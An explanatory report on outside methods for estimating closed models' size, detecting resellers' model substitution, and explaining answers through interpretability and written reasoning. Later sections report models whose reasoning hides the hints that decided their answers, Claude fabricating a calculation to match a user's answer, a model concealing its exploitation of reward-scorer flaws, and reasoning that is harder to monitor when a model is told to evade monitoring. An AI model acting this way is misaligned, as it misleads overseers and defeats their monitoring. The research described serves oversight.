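Ellis and colleagues developed a method, NightVision, that needs only the log probability of the token the API returns. To fill in a column, they have to send the same prompt repeatedly until enough different tokens have come up. They used strings of five random characters as prompts, including emoji, Braille and Arabic letters, because a model has little basis for predicting what comes next. A prompt like "The capital of France is" wouldn't work well, because the model would nearly always answer "Paris".

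They also set the temperature to 2. The API divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. After one of the random strings, the 100 most likely tokens together had 68% of the probability at the normal setting and 14% at a temperature of 2.

The researchers used 20,000 prompts and sampled each one up to a million times. The resulting table had gaps because different prompts produced different tokens. Their software repeatedly deleted the prompt or token with the largest share of gaps until no gaps were left. The smaller table showed no sharp drop to mark the hidden dimension, so the software estimated it from a bend in a smooth curve and rounded up to a multiple of 128.

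On 32 open-weight models, the estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and twelve were within 10%, but the worst errors were between 49% and 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the difficult models, the software looked for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077 even with a million samples per prompt, well below the true value of 4,096.

Response times can then give the depth. Before a model writes its first token, it has to process the whole prompt, and in each layer it compares the prompt's tokens with one another. For long prompts, the time is roughly:

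*T* ≈ *βLℓ*²*d* + *α*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* is the length of the prompt, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to models whose design is known. If a model has the same hidden dimension as a 32-layer reference model but its response time grows 1.5 times as fast with *ℓ*², it should have about 48 layers.

Ellis and colleagues estimate the parameter count from the depth, the hidden dimension and the vocabulary size *V*. If a model has the same proportions as Llama 3 8B, their formula is approximately:

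*P* ≈ 2*Vd* + 13*Ld*²

For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 1.05 billion plus 6.98 billion, or 8.03 billion, which is correct. The formula's result can be far too high or too low for a model with different proportions.

For models above three billion parameters, the average error was about 53% for both depth and parameter count. Errors for smaller models were often over 100%. Even the 53% error was for estimates made with the hidden dimension already known. When the team used its own estimates of the hidden dimension, on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The two comparisons may not cover quite the same models, which could explain the lower error for depth. With a 65% error, a model with 20 billion parameters could be estimated to have 7 billion or 33 billion.

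The method is also expensive. For models with billions of parameters, it needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. To estimate the hidden dimension to within 30%, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias method. Collecting a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts takes 20 billion requests, which would take about 230 days at a thousand requests a second. A provider would probably notice, and it might change the model before the test finished. The timing measurements alone need only 10 million tokens, or $10 at the same price, but they can't give the depth without the hidden dimension.

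Ellis and colleagues ran all the models themselves and did not test a commercial API. On a commercial service, other customers' requests and the provider's choice of hardware would also affect response times. The method also wouldn't work on Claude or recent Gemini models, whose APIs return no log probabilities. The experiments are good evidence that a single log probability still leaks information about a model's design, but they don't show that anyone could measure a leading chatbot this way.

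### Size from famous texts

Because larger models tend to memorize more, outsiders can also estimate a model's size from what it has memorized. This requires only text output, so they can test Claude and Gemini as well.

Nikolić gave the models fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. After "be or not to be that is the", for example, the right answer is "question". Nikolić sampled 100 fragments of each length from each text, phrased every request in five ways, and counted an answer as correct if any of the five replies was right. With four obscure texts added for comparison, the test used 123,000 prompts per model but only a few million tokens, so it is far cheaper to run than NightVision.

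The method then combines each model's accuracy figures into a single number, *z*, chosen to separate the models as widely as possible. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 open-weight models of known size:

size in billions of parameters ≈ 41.18 × *e*^(0.62*z*)

An increase of 1 in *z* therefore multiplies the estimated size by about 1.86. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Nikolić then left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18. All the estimates were within a factor of two.

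That test is somewhat easier than it looks, because several of the models are closely related. The two largest, for instance, are both Nous Research versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so when one was left out, the curve was still fitted to the other. The calibration set also had no models larger than 405 billion parameters.

The method assumes that all developers trained on the famous texts to a similar extent. Nikolić could not check this directly but found that models largely agreed on which texts were easier to complete. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.91 for the famous texts and 0.43 for the obscure ones. This agreement supports the assumption, although models could also agree because some texts are more predictable.

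All 19 models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide parameters into groups ("experts") and use only a few groups at a time. One version of Qwen 3 has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only about 3.4 billion per token. Nikolić gives only a lower bound on the size of such models. This bound is half the size estimated from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly outperforms, whichever is larger.

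For 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, every bound was below the true size, but some were much too low to be useful. They ranged from 11% of the true size, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, to 86%, for WizardLM-2 8x22B. The curve put WizardLM-2 at 302 billion parameters when it has 176 billion, and the bound held only because Nikolić had halved the estimate. Nikolić argues that the curve should never overestimate a mixture-of-experts model, because such a model can't remember more than a dense model of the same total size.

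For closed models, Nikolić's lower bounds include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash and 111 billion for GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The three OpenAI models share a bound because the largest dense model that each of them clearly outperformed was Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. MiMo-V2-Pro got the same bound, although it has a trillion parameters. The matching bounds are therefore weak evidence for Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI may have improved its models without making them larger, though this is possible.

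### Size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models' knowledge of facts instead of their recall of exact wording. Its 1,400 questions range from easy to very obscure, and many ask for the year an institution was founded or the field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. If an institution could plausibly have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the right year takes about nine bits. Earlier experiments suggest that models store two to four bits per parameter, so each founding year should take roughly two to five parameters.

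The first version, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure circulated widely online. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. One was that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although under the method described in the original paper, wrong answers could push a model's score for a group of questions below zero. The rounding raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and made the gap between small and large models look narrower than it was. Each extra point of accuracy then seemed to require far more parameters, which inflated the estimates for the best models.

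Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They claim only that the method is very sensitive to such choices, not that the new estimate is correct.

Li agreed with much of the criticism and said that an AI agent had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days. Recalculating GPT-5.5's size with different scoring rules and reference models gave estimates ranging from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest."

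The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and calibrates on 93 open-weight models. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy, so scoring five points higher roughly doubles a model's estimated size. When Li held out each model in turn, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size and 86% were within a factor of three. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that interval may be too narrow, because only two of the reference models have more than a trillion parameters.

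### Where the two memory methods disagree

The table compares Nikolić's lower bounds with the estimates in Li's revised paper. Gemini 3 Flash is missing because Li used a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions by difficulty and therefore excluded the whole family.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
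| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |

These figures don't strictly contradict each other, since a lower bound is compatible with any larger size. Much of the gap comes from calibration, because Nikolić compares every model with dense ones, while Li includes mixture-of-experts models at their full size.

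But the methods disagree about which models are larger. Without the safety margin, Nikolić's curve puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 866 billion parameters and GPT-4.1 at 122 billion, about one-seventh the size. In Li's results, GPT-4.1 is the larger of the two. The methods also disagree about Anthropic's small models. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's bound rises from 35 billion to 49 billion parameters, while Li's original estimate falls by more than half.

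Post-training could explain both cases. Li's test counts a refusal as a failure to answer, so a model appears smaller if it says more often that it doesn't know. Li's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 without extended reasoning are about 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, and it isn't evidence that Anthropic's models are shrinking. Nikolić's test has a similar weakness, because training a model not to recite books would lower its score. Refusals also partly explain why GPT-4.1 recited so little of *Harry Potter* for Ahmed and colleagues.

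Sometimes both methods fail on the same model. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but Li's method gives an estimate of about 18 billion and Nikolić's curve gives 37 billion. If a closed model had been trained in a similar way, outsiders could not tell that both estimates were far too low.

### What insiders say about training compute

Outsiders also estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per training token for each active parameter (a parameter the model uses for that token). For closed models, outsiders must guess the number of training tokens and active parameters, often from the API's price and speed. These guesses depend on assumptions about the provider's chips, how efficiently it uses them and its profit margin.

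Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X. According to a LessWrong thread in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the operation count includes post-training.

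In that thread, Vladimir Nesov says the disclosure changed his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which the rule of thumb converts to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. To keep the new figures consistent with Anthropic's prices, he also had to assume that the company uses its chips less efficiently. Since two such different models can fit the same prices, outsiders can infer fairly little about size from prices alone.

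Nesov assumes that the Opus 4 models have eight times as many parameters as they use per token, so his new guess implies about 3.6 trillion in total. This is above Nikolić's bound for Opus 4.6 and within Li's interval, but the top of that interval is ten times the bottom, so falling within it is only weak evidence for the guess.

Kaplan's statement covers "most" of the year's Claude models but gives no figure for any particular one, and Nesov points out that Fable and Mythos may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders also can't check the statement, which is the company's own account. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve two weeks after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one covering models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text, so the curves show how much each company's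 models have improved at prediction, but not how many parameters they have.

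## Can users tell which model is answering them?

A user usually can't tell from a single reply which model wrote it. A tester who compares many replies with those from a trusted copy of the model can often detect a difference, but finding its cause is much harder.

### The two versions of GPT-4

By mid-2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions that OpenAI had released in March and June. Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the share of correct answers on one test, which involved judging whether a number was prime, had dropped from 98% to 2%.

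*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get full marks by calling every number prime. When given 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The default guess had changed, but neither version was really checking for factors.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. They chose these composites at random, so more than half were likely to be even, which made them easier than the critics' composites, which had no factor below 30. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, which the March version did and the June version didn't. Without that request, accuracy was 60% for the March version and 51% for the June version, so most of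 the fall came from the June version not following the instruction.

The coding test is a clearer case of a change in format. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version scored 70%. The model had probably become better at coding, but a company's software that ran the replies directly would still have stopped working.

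### Why the model behind a name can change

OpenAI had given the March and June versions separate names, so the researchers knew which one they were testing. Users often see only one name, and the developer can update the model behind it.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can also compress it through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed version needs fewer expensive chips. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe other possibilities in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, such as using a smaller model to save money or sending requests to a different version when the usual one is busy.

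Users may also reach a model through an intermediary. Gateways sell access to many developers' models through one account, and some resellers offer closed models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

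Users can't reliably tell which model is answering by asking it. Cai and colleagues got models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba to say they were Llama by putting that claim in the system prompt. Tian (2026) reports in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, even without such a prompt.

### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one unexpected reply doesn't prove that a service is running a different model. Users can instead collect replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

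Suppose a tester asks a trusted copy to name a fruit five times, and it answers "apple" every time. The service answers "apple" once and "mango" four times. Two replies from the trusted copy always match, two from the service match in 60% of pairs, and a reply from each matches in 20% of pairs. The tester adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third:

1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2

If the two sets came from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. To find out whether 1.2 could be due to chance, the tester divides the ten replies into two groups of five in every possible way. Of the 252 divisions, 12 give 1.2 or more, so the *p*-value is about 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

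Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this kind of test, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), on longer replies. These almost never match exactly, so the researchers counted the positions at which two replies had the same token or character. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression. (Power is the chance of detecting a real difference.)

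They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. The test flagged 11 of them, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Different settings could have caused this, so it doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses, and the team did not share the results with it before publication.

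### One reply per prompt

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user prompts only once, because a provider might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times. They also generate 100 replies to each prompt with their own copy of the model.

Each reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' positions in the trusted model's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. If the service's reply scores higher than 93 of the 100 trusted replies, its rank is 0.93. When both models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten of 100 ranks above 0.9. If 30 are above 0.9, the service is producing unlikely tokens more often than the trusted model would.

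The researchers compared this test with MMD, giving each test 100 requests to the service. They varied the share of replies that came from a substitute model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. A test that flagged services at random would score about 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
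| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank-based test is usually better, though sometimes only slightly, and neither test can reliably detect 8-bit compression. Similarly, programs that Cai and colleagues trained to tell 8-bit models from the originals were right about half the time. A change this hard to detect may also matter less to most users. The rank-based test needs fewer requests to the service but no less computing, since 100 prompts require 10,000 replies from the tester's own copy of the model.

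On real services, both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials. Their results differed for Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, which MMD flagged in every trial and the rank-based test in 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, and this formatting difference had made the model look like a different one, as with GPT-4's code. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

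### Why closed models are harder to check

Anyone with suitable hardware can run a trusted copy of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's API, which a tester can use to check a reseller but not the developer. If OpenAI moved some ChatGPT users to a smaller model without telling them, nobody outside the company would have an authentic copy to compare it with. Comparing new replies with saved ones could reveal a change, but not its cause. The rank-based test doesn't work for closed models because it needs the trusted model's full list of likely tokens.

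People who test resellers therefore often use fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic patterns in its replies. They ask many known models the same questions, train a classifier on the answers, and use it to find which known model the reseller's model most resembles.

### What audits of resellers and gateways found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues fingerprinted 24 endpoints at three resellers, and 11 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions.

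In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A dishonest reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that switch, so some of these may be errors or harmless version changes.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same quality either. Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions, while the three resellers scored about 37%, even though all three matched the model's fingerprint. The researchers could not determine the cause. Jailbreak tests also gave different results through resellers, so a safety paper that used a reseller may have reported the wrong figures for the model it named.

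*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unnamed commercial gateways. Its classifier recognized 97% of replies from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and at three it was below 50%. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. The low shares are good evidence that something differed from OpenAI's API, but it may not have been the model, because a gateway that cuts off part of a prompt could also change the replies.

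Some services may use a substitute model for only a fraction of replies. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test for this by asking for random numbers, because models differ in which numbers they return most often. The smaller the fraction, the more replies the tester has to collect. In their experiments with commercial models, detecting a substitute typically took about 8 requests when it answered 40% of the time and about 64 when it answered 5% of the time. A stricter test, with 80 requests and 30% of replies replaced, detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false positives. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives, which were too similar to separate reliably.

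Zhang, Zhang and Qin could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. They attribute this to compression and to differences in the low-level software that runs the model. A test this sensitive can also distinguish two honest providers, so a positive result is weak evidence of cheating.

### A fingerprint that spreads

Most of these methods test a model at the start of a new conversation. In November 2026, Tian showed that a model continuing another model's conversation can take on the earlier model's fingerprint.

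A reseller could exploit this by using the advertised model for the first four turns and a cheaper one after that. A program normally resends the whole conversation with every request, so the later turns cost the most. The switch would cut the bill by 52–61% in Tian's eight-turn conversations. It also made the substitute harder to recognize. When Claude Haiku took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's detection rate was 54%, compared with 87% when Haiku had written the whole conversation. For a DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 97% to 72%.

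This seems to happen because the substitute imitates the style of the earlier replies. Much of the effect disappeared when another model paraphrased those replies. When Tian had them rewritten in the style of a third model, the substitute's next reply shifted towards that model's style instead.

Tests can also wrongly flag an honest service when conversations are long. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. A test calibrated on new conversations therefore flagged the genuine model every time in long conversations. The MMD test had the same problem with all nine models Tian tried, flagging them in 55–100% of trials.

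Tian sends the same conversation to the developer's official API and checks whether the reseller's reply stands out from the official ones. With four official replies for each of four turns, the method detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. For Sonnet, this cost about $0.45 per conversation. The tester has to collect the official replies at about the same time as the reseller's. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations. Tian simulated the switches and did not test any commercial reseller, so it's unknown whether any of them switch models.

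### What log probabilities and secure hardware would add

A determined provider can defeat output-only tests, for instance by spotting likely test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

Log probabilities make small changes to a model easier to detect. Chauvin and colleagues found their one-token method more sensitive than existing audits and 1,000 times cheaper. But the provider also controls the log probabilities it returns. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could run the genuine model only for questions it suspects are tests, and return that model's log probabilities.

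A provider could instead prove which model it ran. Cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for this. Gao and colleagues cite one that took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware more promising. It runs the model in a protected part of the chip, which can issue a signed record of the software and weights it loaded. A customer could compare this record with one published by the developer, without seeing the weights. But the provider would have to install the hardware and offer the records, and a reseller that substitutes cheaper models has little reason to do so.

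## Can outsiders explain why a chatbot gives an answer?

Outsiders can often find out which parts of a prompt changed a chatbot's answer, but they can rarely explain how the model computed it. Even developers, who have the weights, can explain only some answers, and those only partly.

Someone can know a model's design and still be unable to explain its answers. Anyone who runs Llama 3.1 8B, for example, knows its design and can record every calculation behind a reply. But the record contains billions of multiplications per token, with no indication of which ones mattered or what the numbers represent. Interpretability research tries to turn such records into explanations people can understand.

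### Tracing one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have linked Dallas to Texas and then Texas to its capital, or memorized a similar sentence.

Activations are the numbers that represent each token between layers. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original with 30 million "features". Only around a hundred features are active for any one token, and many features match a recognizable concept. For example, if a feature is active mainly in passages about Texas, the researchers label it "Texas".

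Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to connect the features. For each pair, software calculates:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature adds 1.5 and another feature subtracts 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3. Repeating this calculation for all active features produces a network called an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the least important ones, and researchers group similar features by hand.

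In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well as the two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team had to test it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affected the answer.

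Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even these explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues ran a test on a smaller model, leaving out the easiest tokens, and the replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

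The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of the model that moves information from one token to another. So a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there. Each graph also explains only one token, and a chatbot's reply may have hundreds.

### Newer methods and their limits

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Descriptions that allow a closer match earn a higher reward. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

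The team used this at Anthropic to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

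Unlike the explanation for Dallas, this one goes back to the training data, a step that an outsider with only the weights could not have taken.

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers therefore give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no direct way to check claims about what the model "believes".

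Researchers can test whether a description is connected to the model's behaviour at all. When Claude was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and converted the edit into a change in the activations. This steered the rhyme as intended about half the time.

Researchers still disagree about where to look for explanations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers have assumed. If they are right, researchers may not need a replacement model, which would remove one source of error. The team works at the startup Goodfire, and The Information reports on the work of one member, Nick Cammarata, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

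Two leading companies have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

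### What outsiders can do with open weights

Outsiders can use many of these methods on open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for making attribution graphs, and a website for exploring them. Users of the library can also change a feature's activity and see how the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained describers for several open models. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey released a tool that lists concepts represented in a model's middle layers, with an online demonstration for Qwen3.6-27B.

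Researchers have found steps very similar to those in the Dallas result outside Anthropic's models. In work cited by *ADAG* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B first recalled the state and then its capital. *ADAG* itself automates the grouping and labelling that researchers previously did by hand.

Two models that answer a geography question in the same way may differ on something else, such as whether to refuse a medical question, because their developers post-trained them differently. The tools also don't transfer directly, because a replacement model trained for Qwen takes Qwen's activations as input, and outsiders have no access to GPT-6's. A closed chatbot's answer may also depend on a hidden system prompt, a classifier or a switch to another model, none of which would appear in a trace of an open-weight model.

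### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out something that affected the answer or describe steps that the model didn't take, so it may not be an accurate explanation. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

A common test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful uses hints. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model now answers C. The hint probably changed the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it. If hints change 100 answers and the reasoning mentions this in 25 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

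*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints they used at rates as low as 25%. It also reports Young's tests of 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

The 87.5% doesn't measure how often the reasoning was faithful, because Young searched for keywords, and a model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided its answer. The figure also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the models and counting methods were different. But the gap between reasoning and answers is large enough to suggest that someone who reads only the answer will miss a lot.

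Researchers can also alter a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that some model families are much easier to monitor through their reasoning than others, so a result for one family is weak evidence about another.

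Attribution graphs can sometimes show directly that a chatbot did not follow the steps it wrote. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.76. The graph indicated that Claude had got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5, and showed no sign of a real calculation. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at those instead. On an easier problem that used the square root of 64, it correctly wrote 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

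Written reasoning may be getting less informative. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where it was explicitly told to evade monitoring. The company attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. However, OpenAI found that Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

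### Who can read the reasoning?

People who run open-weight models can read every token of the reasoning. Customers of the largest closed developers get much less:

| Model | Reasoning that a user can read |
|---|---|
| Claude 5 and later, through the API | None by default, a summary on request |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier, through the API | A summary |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models, through the API | None by default, a summary on request |
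| OpenAI's gpt-oss, downloaded | All of it |
| DeepSeek-R1, downloaded | All of it |

Anthropic's API guide page *Thinking* says no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it. Some recent Claude models may also refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the reply. OpenAI's guide says its API doesn't return reasoning text either, though customers pay for the hidden tokens and can see how many there were. *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the rule that customers must opt in to summaries. For its open-weight model, by contrast, OpenAI explains in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* how companies that host the model can pass on the raw text.

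A summary of the chatbot's reasoning works poorly in a hint test because, if it doesn't mention the hint, the researcher can't tell whether the reasoning left it out or the summarizer did. Access to the raw reasoning would let outsiders repeat these experiments on the chatbots that most people use. It would also help users find the step where a long answer went wrong.

Anthropic's stated reason for showing only summaries is "preventing misuse". The guide doesn't give details, but one obvious risk is that a rival could train its own model on thousands of examples of the raw reasoning, which shows step by step how a model solves a problem. This is a plausible reason not to give the text to every customer, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from auditors who have agreed to keep it confidential.

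Another argument is that publishing the reasoning could make it less candid. If anyone could read it, a company would be under pressure to train away anything rude or alarming, and the model might learn to stop writing such things without changing how it behaves. Lindsey and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some support to this worry. Researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and penalized it for referring to those flaws. The model kept exploiting them but concealed this when asked. An internal feature related to the flaws was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one of 100 when the same text appeared without the chat format.

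That experiment shows the danger of penalizing candour. A company could avoid it by publishing the reasoning and never training on it, but might not keep to this after a few embarrassing screenshots. Secrecy hasn't solved the problem either, since Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor even though OpenAI hides it from customers. The case for letting independent researchers read raw reasoning seems stronger than the case for showing it to everyone.

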